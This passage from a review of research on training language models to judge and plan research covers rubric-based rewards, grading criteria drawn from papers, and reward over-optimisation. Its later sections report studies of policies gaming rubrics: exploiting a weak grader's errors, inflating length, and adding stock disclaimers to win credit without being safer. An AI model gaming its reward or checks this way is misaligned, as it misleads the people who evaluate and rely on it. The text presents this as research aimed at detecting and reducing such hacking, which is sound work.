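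Training mainly taught the models where each tier begins and ends, so the small models' results don't show that they judge research better than editors. The small models had seen thousands of examples, while the editors had to draw the lines for themselves. The editors barely agreed on exact tiers (0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better (0.307 on a similar scale). The general-purpose models also had trouble placing the boundaries. When the task was only to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84.3%, a much narrower gap than in the four-tier test. GPT-4.1 was already right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning.

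The models may also have learned to recognise journals. The management tiers, for example, consist of 19 journals, which differ in the subjects they favour and how they frame questions, and a pitch retains much of this information. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues revealed the tier, models not trained on labelled pitches would not score near chance, since their training data presumably covers journal rankings. But a model can have information about a journal's prestige without being able to link subjects to that journal, and training on thousands of labelled pitches would teach it those links. Training on some journals in each tier and testing on others would help to distinguish research judgement from journal recognition.

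The fine-tuned models were more reliable when they were more confident. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average, so Gong and colleagues propose using them to sort the easy cases and leaving the rest to people. The standards a model learns can also go out of date. In management, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones, and it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to journals becoming more selective.

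Training a model to reason before it answered did not help. Gong and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, and their model reached only 40.3% in management. They suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it without being able to explain it, so a model learns it better from examples than from argument. Wen and colleagues also found that writing out reasons hurt accuracy. But Tong and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning and improved a great deal, so the particular training set-up may explain the poor results.

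### Comparing proposals with what a field went on to do

Gong and colleagues concede that publication records may be biased towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Citations have a similar problem, which training could make worse. If researchers choose projects that a citation model rates highly, more papers on those topics will appear and cite one another, and the next set of training data will seem to confirm the model's ratings. How much harm this would do depends on how good the ideas outside the mainstream are.

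Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that question in *IdeaTaste*. They gave language model agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas in 2026.

To compare the literature behind each idea, they measured the overlap between reference lists, which is the number of papers in both lists divided by the number in either. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share 8, the overlap is 8/32, or 25%. Each proposal's score is its overlap with the closest human paper, and each human paper's score is its overlap with the closest proposal. The final score combines the averages of these two sets of scores so that it is high only if both averages are. A set of proposals that all came from one popular area of the field would have a low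 second average.

To compare the ideas themselves, one language model summarised every document in five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and another decided which parts matched. Each part has weight $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more. The weight is 1 if half of the human papers have such a match and 4 if one in sixteen does.

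The agents reached about 26% of the human level on references and 18% on ideas. The human level is low because researchers in the same area mostly work on different things. Human papers scored between 16% and 21% against one another on references and between 11% and 14% on ideas, so the agents' raw scores were about 5% and 2%. Each set held 300 proposals, which left fewer chances of a close match, but larger sets scored little better and levelled off well below the human level, even when there were as many proposals as papers.

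In one experiment on automated research, agents came closer to human researchers in what they studied than in how they studied it. Agents with assigned topics covered most of the tasks and methods that people used, but only about half of the combinations. The agents also repeated themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, choosing its own topics in machine learning systems, scored 17% for the variety of its ideas, compared with 85% for the human papers. Training a policy to score well with a single judge of popularity would do little to encourage more varied ideas.

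To find out whether the unmatched proposals were neglected opportunities, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. These are the average scores out of 100.

| Measure | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none | Papers that matched a proposal | Papers that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
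| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| Overall rating | 39.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |

The proposals that no human paper shared scored lowest on all three measures, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they were weaker ideas, not overlooked ones. This suggests that the community was not ignoring many good ideas, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who trains models on its choices. But the overall ratings of the two kinds of proposal are only 1.3 points apart, with 48 proposals in each group. The difference lies mainly in expected success, and the Stanford reviewers were bad at predicting success. Reviewers from the same community may also expect less of an approach because it is unfamiliar.

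The comparison with human papers is less reliable. Reviewers saw the abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked. They also judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so the blinding was only partly effective.

Agreement with the community was a poor guide to quality when Zhong and colleagues compared whole models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores but the highest rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Perhaps vague proposals match more easily because they specify less. Zhong and colleagues say that matching measures whether agents anticipate what a community does, and that a high score does not imply better research.

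### Learning one researcher's taste

A research community's citation and publication record averages the judgements of people who disagree, so a model trained on it cannot serve both a researcher who values novelty and one who wants widely applicable results. Fan and colleagues tried to start from a shared judgement and adjust it to each person. In their study, seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals.

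Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth, and these scores are the same for everyone. A person's preference between two proposals then depends on

$$U = w \cdot x + \text{adjustments from rules}$$

where $x$ lists the differences between the two proposals' scores and $w$ lists how much the person cares about each criterion. Suppose proposal A is one point more novel than proposal B and one point less general. Somebody with a weight of 0.6 on novelty and 0.3 on generality gets $U = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$, which is positive and means A. Somebody with the weights reversed gets −0.3 and prefers B. The rules cover preferences that fixed weights can't express, such as caring about novelty only in certain kinds of project.

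The starting weights and rules come from a panel of language models that were shown how each line of research later developed. Fan and colleagues used the panel's verdicts to correct a system that is given only the proposal. The 15 comparisons then shift the weights and add personal rules.

On ten further pairs per researcher, the personalised system scored 0.693. A score of 1 would mean that it predicted every choice correctly in both orders, and confident choices counted for more. A language model given the 15 comparisons in its instructions scored 0.479. Fan and colleagues also personalised Tong and colleagues' citation judge in the same way, and it scored 0.644, so citations were a worse starting point than the panel's verdicts.

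The shared judgement scored 0.680 with no personal adjustment. Adjusting the weights left it at 0.679, while personal rules raised it to 0.693. With 70 test pairs, each pair contributes about 0.014 to the score on average, so personalisation gained about one correct answer. For two researchers who made opposite choices, the personal rules recovered more of the disagreement than new weights alone. This shows that the method can represent individual taste, but it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

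Twenty researchers from quantum science, computer science, statistics and medicine also tried the system. They browsed proposals selected by either the personalised ranking or a language model with the researcher's history in its prompt. When the two rankings disagreed and a researcher was more interested in one choice than the other, the researcher preferred the personalised ranking's choice 68% of the time. Comparing the personalised ranking with the shared judgement would have shown whether personalisation made any difference.

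## Turning published papers into grading criteria

A model trained on citations or publication records can learn which papers a community valued, but these records leave out the reasons. The text of each paper describes a problem, the method its authors chose and the difficulties they had to handle. A language model can turn that description into a rubric for grading other plans to solve the same problem.

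*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational testing, where they make grading standards explicit and repeatable. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, is a prominent example for language models. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each.

Gunjal and colleagues used grading criteria to train models, rather than to test them as HealthBench does. They had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, then used scores on these rubrics as rewards in GRPO.

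### Marking an answer with a weighted sum

A rubric for one question has $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the grader sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \cdots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) during the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the full deficit is 780 milliequivalents, but doctors should start with about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. Suppose answer A calculates the 780, notes the severity and recommends giving the full amount at once, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation. The table shows both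 answers' marks on four of the rubric's seven criteria, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues assigned to essential, important and optional criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full deficit correctly | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
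| Notes that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

The safer answer scores higher, but the dangerous one still gets three-quarters of the safer answer's mark because its correct arithmetic partly makes up for its bad advice. A negative weight can prevent this. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that allows negative weights and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. Adding a fifth criterion, with a weight of −1.0 for recommending the full dose at once, would lower answer A's reward to 0.3/3.0, or 0.10.

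A formal check is the case with a single criterion of weight 1, where the formula reduces to $r = c_1$. The important difference is that a program sets $c_1$ for the Fibonacci function, while a language model has to read the medical answer and decide.

Having several criteria also helps GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a policy succeeds once in ten attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time. With partial credit, a near miss earns a higher reward than a hopeless attempt.

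Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The trained model scored 23.9% when a judge marked each answer out of ten, and 35.9% when the judge also saw a rubric for the question. In their main experiments, having the judge give an overall mark using the rubric worked slightly better than adding up the criteria by formula. Removing the importance labels from the criteria did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), but using one generic list of criteria for every question worked poorly. Criteria that fit the question therefore seem to matter more than exact weights.

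### From a paper to ten criteria

Medical questions often come with a reference answer, but a research plan has no single right answer. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took their criteria from published papers instead. The team, at Meta and several European universities and institutes, used this procedure:

1. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, reads a paper and describes up to three ideas that it has not met before.
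2. For each idea, it writes a research goal describing the situation the paper's authors faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a summary of the authors' own solution.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts the 15 criteria to ten and keeps the best of the three sets.
4. The policy, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
5. A frozen copy of the policy, which training doesn't change, marks the plans using the goal, the criteria and the summary.
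6. GRPO adjusts the policy towards the plans with higher marks.

The main training set came from 6,872 machine learning papers. In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that tells language models how to use software tools. The plan has to describe an automated system that revises the documentation using the models' experience with the tools. Five of the ten criteria restate requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The other five add requirements, including that the system explore diverse ways to use a tool and that it decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions.

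For each criterion, the grader looks at the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines it violates. The guidelines require that part to do everything the criterion asks, be specific, have no overlooked flaws, be well justified, avoid unnecessary cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit with the rest of the plan. The plan meets the criterion only if that part violates none of them. A plan that promises "diverse exploration" without saying how to achieve it therefore gets no credit for that criterion.

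The reward is the share of criteria that count, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required format. A plan that satisfies seven criteria out of ten gets 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Early versions of the training produced much longer plans, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria and language models tend to favour length. With the penalty, a plan that satisfies every criterion but exceeds the limit gets 0, the same as a short plan that satisfies none. The policy can still reason at greater length before it writes the plan.

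Both the specific criteria and the general guidelines improved the results of training. In tests with a smaller policy, training with both raised the share of criteria satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet. The share reached only 20.9% without the specific criteria and 19.8% without the guidelines. Training the policy to imitate summaries of the published solutions lowered the share to 3.4%. The resulting policy copied the summaries' style, down to the opening word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

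### Why marking is easier than planning

A model can improve by learning from marks given by a copy of itself because the copy has an answer key. To write a good plan for the documentation system, the policy has to identify that endless revision could make the documentation worse, and then devise a way to stop. The grader's answer key states that a plan needs a stopping rule, so the grader only has to look for one, which many people could do even if they would never have thought of the problem.

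The key helps less with the guidelines, because it shows what a plan should cover but not whether a justification is convincing or a cheaper method would do. Three stronger models that marked the same plans agreed moderately well on whether a plan covered a criterion (0.57 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on whether its rationale was justified (0.20 to 0.35). The frozen grader was also poor at judging cost. As training went on, it marked the plans as more economical, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked them as less economical.

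### The experts' verdict

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the policy before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes for each comparison, 225 hours in all. In a pilot, one annotator had used a language model to do the work, so the instructions for the main study contained hidden text that would affect the answers of anyone who pasted the instructions into a language model.

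The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. They were unanimous on 33 goals and favoured the trained model on 31 of them. If every expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model whatever the goal, we would expect slightly more unanimous verdicts, about 34 for the trained model and three against. The study is therefore good evidence that the plans improved overall, but it gives little sign that the experts agreed on which plans had improved. Tied scores may hide some agreement.

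The experts preferred the trained model's plans most often for meeting the goal's requirements (77% of the time), expected results (73%) and soundness (73%). They preferred them less often for clarity (44%) and feasibility (36%), and found them more complicated. The preference on expected results may not mean the plans would produce better results, because nobody carried them out and the Stanford reviewers' scores for proposals barely predicted how the projects turned out. More complicated plans could also be more likely to fail in practice.

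After comparing the plans, the experts rated each criterion from 1 to 5. They gave 84% of the criteria a 4 or 5, meaning that a good plan would probably or certainly have to satisfy them. This is a good result for the extraction method, because no person had written or edited the criteria. Still, a good plan could do without one or two of the criteria in a typical set of ten.

### Preprints and medicine

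The same procedure also worked on medical papers and on preprints from eight subjects, including physics and economics. Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12% to 22%. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, rather than human experts, marked these plans against the extracted criteria. The table shows the share of criteria satisfied, averaged across the three graders, for a model trained on papers from each field.

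| Source of the goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Medical papers | 39.6% | 45.0% |

The 22% gain is for machine learning. The relative gains are about 12% for preprints and 14% for medicine, or three to five more criteria satisfied per hundred. A model trained on medical papers improved by about 17% on the preprints, more than the model trained on preprints did. Much of what the models learned must therefore be general good practice in planning rather than knowledge of a particular field.

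The gains also depend on how the three models judge the plans. When Goel and colleagues asked them which plan they preferred overall, Claude 4 Sonnet chose the trained model's plan only 29% of the time for both preprints and medicine. GPT-5-Thinking chose it 56% of the time for preprints and 61% for medicine, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 65% and 69% of the time. Claude may be the worst judge of the three, since in machine learning it agreed with the experts' majority only half the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking. But only experts in the other fields could settle this, and following a bad plan would do the most harm in medicine.

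### What the method leaves to people

The policy never chooses a research goal. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to the researchers who will use the model, and told the experts in their study not to consider whether a goal was novel or significant. The training goals come from papers that somebody thought worth writing and, in machine learning, that reviewers accepted. The policy therefore can't learn from the reward to recognise a question that isn't worth asking, and would probably write a thorough plan for a pointless goal with clear constraints.

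This makes the problem easier, because whether a plan includes a control experiment is much more clear-cut than whether the experiment matters. It also means that the method teaches, at most, the part of research taste that concerns how to approach a question someone else has chosen.

### Whether the criteria penalise other good plans

A problem may have several good solutions, but each rubric comes from a paper that describes one. To allow for this, Goel and colleagues instructed the model that writes the criteria to leave out minor details of the paper's solution, and told the grader that the summary describes only one possible approach. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to develop research ideas from earlier literature, gives its criteria writer a similar instruction. Its criteria are meant to check whether a proposal engages with gaps in earlier work, not whether it reproduces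 the published method.

Instructions don't guarantee that the criteria turn out that way. In the documentation example, a plan could sensibly stop revising when models no longer got better at using the tools, but the criterion about comparing successive versions, read literally, would give that plan no credit. Another criterion requires trial and error modelled on how people learn to use tools, so a plan that relied on error reports from ordinary use would fail it. Experts might well rate such criteria as necessary, because requirements taken from a successful project look reasonable in hindsight. A stricter test would be to find a problem that two papers solved in different ways and grade each solution against the other paper's criteria.

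Criteria can also be too easy to meet. If a criterion can be inferred from the question alone, a policy may be able to satisfy it by restating the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model could infer 31% of the criteria this way in Goel and colleagues' machine learning set and 34% in their preprint set, compared with 12% in HealthBench. Wang and colleagues therefore write the question from a paper's goal and background. They write the reference answer, on which the criteria are based, from the paper's method and experimental design. This reduces the share of inferable criteria to 3.7%.

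Reducing one of these faults tends to worsen the other. A criterion that follows from the goal is fair to every valid plan but easy to satisfy. One that nobody could infer from the goal tests whether the planner has thought further, but it may also test whether the planner made the same choice as the paper. A low share of inferable criteria is therefore not purely an improvement. Wang and colleagues got better results by drafting some criteria from the question alone and others with the reference answer in view, then keeping the ten most important. A small model trained on this mixture scored 14.2% on their test of methodological innovation, compared with 13.2% when all the criteria were drafted from the question alone and 12.3% when all were drafted with the answer in view.

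Unfair criteria probably do less damage in training than in a single exam. The policy can't see the criteria, so it can't learn the stopping rule favoured in one particular paper. Across thousands of papers, it can only learn what many rubrics have in common, such as including controls and giving details. But it could also learn to hedge by adding components in case a hidden criterion requires them, which may be another reason why the experts found the trained model's plans less feasible. The policy will also learn any habit that most papers in a field share, good or bad.

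### Criteria written by experts and by models

Expert-written rubrics are too expensive for most training sets. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse automatic ones are, using 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Judge models then picked the better answer using no criteria, criteria they wrote themselves, or the human criteria.

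| Judge model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judge is the same within each row, so the gap of 22 to 27 points comes from the criteria. Generating more sets of criteria or revising them repeatedly did not close it. The automatic methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered at most 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they generated matched none of the human criteria.

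One request was for a program that would convert database queries from one language to another and "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written criteria required an answer to admit this and say which cases it covered. The model-written criteria required particular software libraries and complete coverage. They led the judge to reject an honest partial solution and accept a program falsely described as handling all cases.

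These figures probably exaggerate the usual gap. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and without criteria some judges did worse than guessing. The models also had to write their criteria from the request alone. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench questions, the score was 34.8% with physician-written criteria, 35.9% with criteria that a model wrote using a reference answer, and 32.0% with those it wrote without one. A model that can see a good answer may therefore write criteria about as useful for training as an expert's. Goel and colleagues' criteria writer had an entire paper to work from, which helps explain the experts' favourable ratings. But a paper that reports achieving a goal is unlikely to yield a criterion that gives credit for concluding that the goal is unachievable.

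When models write grading criteria without a reference answer, they tend to miss details that specialists care about. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written medical criteria captured the general intent of a question but not the fine-grained clinical requirements in human-written criteria. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions helped.

Tkachenko and colleagues improved automatic criteria by testing them on real answers. Their system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes any that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one. The resulting marks agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best competing automatic method's marks did. This suggests extra computing can help if the system checks its criteria against actual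 answers. However, the method assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. If the weaker model more often admitted that a request was impossible, the system could discard the criterion that rewards this honesty.

Experts can also contribute without writing whole rubrics. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives criteria from comments that experts leave in the margins of documents. For research proposals, the learned criteria include penalties for questions that are too broad and study designs whose feasibility isn't justified. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, asked specialists to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then compared a model's grades with expert grades that they had held back. They did this before training began, when a bad criterion is still easy to fix. In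 Goel and colleagues' study, by contrast, experts first rated the criteria after the policy had trained on thousands of similar ones.

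## What happens when a model is trained against written criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, study how models exploit rubrics during training. They distinguish two faults. The grader may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. A better grader can correct only the first.

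### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from an automatically generated collection. The researchers trained the model twice in each subject, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more.

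A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose marks never affected training, graded the policy's answers using the same rubrics and instructions. On answers written before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed with it on 92% of both.

A rising reward may mean that the policy is improving, or that it has learned what the grader wrongly accepts. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 questions every 25 training steps and looked only at criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

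$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion at check $t$ but did not credit it at the previous check, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel member accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero.

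| Subject | Exploitation rate, weak grader | Exploitation rate, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Some of this would happen without any learning. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so an error-prone grader will mistakenly credit some criteria for the first time even if the policy hasn't changed. The rate can also rise just because there are fewer real improvements left to make.

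Other measures still indicate a problem with the weak grader. In medicine, its marks kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's average mark rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, whereas the policy trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%. By these measures, training with the weak grader improved the policy overall, but much of the later training was wasted or harmful. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation.

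The strong grader's remaining disputed credits are less clearly errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts, using an agreement scale where 100 is perfect. The strong grader and the panel each scored about 80 in both subjects, even when the panel's verdict had to be unanimous. So when the two disagree, the panel may be wrong.

### Three grading errors

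Across the four training runs, the panel rejected 53,447 new credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the errors into three kinds using these descriptions. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to state that blood plasma increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table illustrates each kind of error with an answer that should not get credit for this criterion.

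| Error | Share of cases | Answer that a grader might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cell mass, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and leaves the reader to work out why |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Says that the total volume of blood increases in pregnancy |

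Graders were instructed to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so the first kind of error breaks an explicit rule. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would give graders fewer chances to make the first kind of error, but would do little about the other two.

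### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

For the most important result, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader and from the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged the answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

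The same models judged the same answers, so careless grading like the weak grader's can't explain this reversal. Training improved what the rubric measured but made the answers worse in the judges' overall opinion. These are the average ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
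| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

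During training, one policy went from meeting 25.6% of the criteria for disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor to meeting 60.4%, yet its safety rating fell slightly. It could meet these criteria by adding a standard sentence, whether or not the rest of the answer was safe. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation, meaning that a policy scores well on the criteria while violating their spirit. It's hard to prevent because a rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

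The extra errors seem to come mainly from the extra length. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not rise. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the policy with a better-balanced rubric to see whether that fixed the problem.

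All these judges are models, and their instructions for judging without the rubric were weighted against long answers that contain errors. The scale for factual correctness counts false claims, so a policy that writes nearly three times as much at the same accuracy scores lower. Judges also had to rate a long answer with several errors below a short answer with none. This may be the right standard for medical advice, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not check whether doctors or patients share it. They compared the panel with experts only on individual criteria, not on overall preferences. They also trained only one policy in each setting.

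Still, each of the three judges preferred the original model on at least 68% of questions, and the drop in conciseness is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the scale. In science, where the strong grader did best, the policy trained with it won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when judges had no rubric.

On HealthBench questions, the medical policy's score rose from 21% to 31%, but its overall rating without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. So Gunjal and colleagues' gains on the same benchmark don't by themselves show that their model's answers improved. Training on a rubric doesn't have to lower quality, though. Human experts preferred the plans from Goel and colleagues' trained policy, which had to keep to a length limit.

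### Over-optimising learned reward models

Before rubrics became common, researchers had measured a similar failure called over-optimisation, which begins when further increases in a proxy reduce what it is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons. Measuring true human preferences throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained a policy against the smaller models. The policy's gold score first rose and then fell, while its scores from the smaller models kept rising.

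Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. The easiest to follow describes best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and measures how far selection has moved the outputs. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel it. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the formula is $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

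Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, the expected gold score would rise half as much. The fall therefore points to something else, such as errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

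Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. The KL penalty, which developers use to stop a policy drifting, did little more than ending training early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in scores with methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

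The weak grader's runs repeat this pattern. The strong grader's run adds a different problem, since more accurate grading can't make the reward reflect a quality that the rubric never mentions. Gao and colleagues' experiment didn't have this problem because the gold model defined quality, so more of its labels could bring the proxy closer to it.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can rely on a shortcut if the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

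Suppose two answers each score one point above their group's average, the first because of a single criterion and the second because of four criteria worth a quarter of a point each. If training randomly drops each criterion half the time, both answers keep an average lead of half a point. But the first answer's lead is either one point or zero, while the second's is usually between a quarter and three-quarters of a point. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal to answers that depend on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

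The researchers trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. For the largest policy, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none. When two criteria mean much the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further.

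Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Training without dropout peaked at 67.5% around step 200, so stopping there would have produced a better model than 600 steps with dropout. But developers need a judge they trust more than the grader to know when to stop, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much.

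Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being given it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's marks peaked.

Neither method deals with faults that the rubric omits. Dropping criteria can't penalise them, and the narrowing gap shows only that the policy's answers are getting closer to ones written to satisfy the rubric.

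### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions by attacking the rubric before any policy trains on it:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
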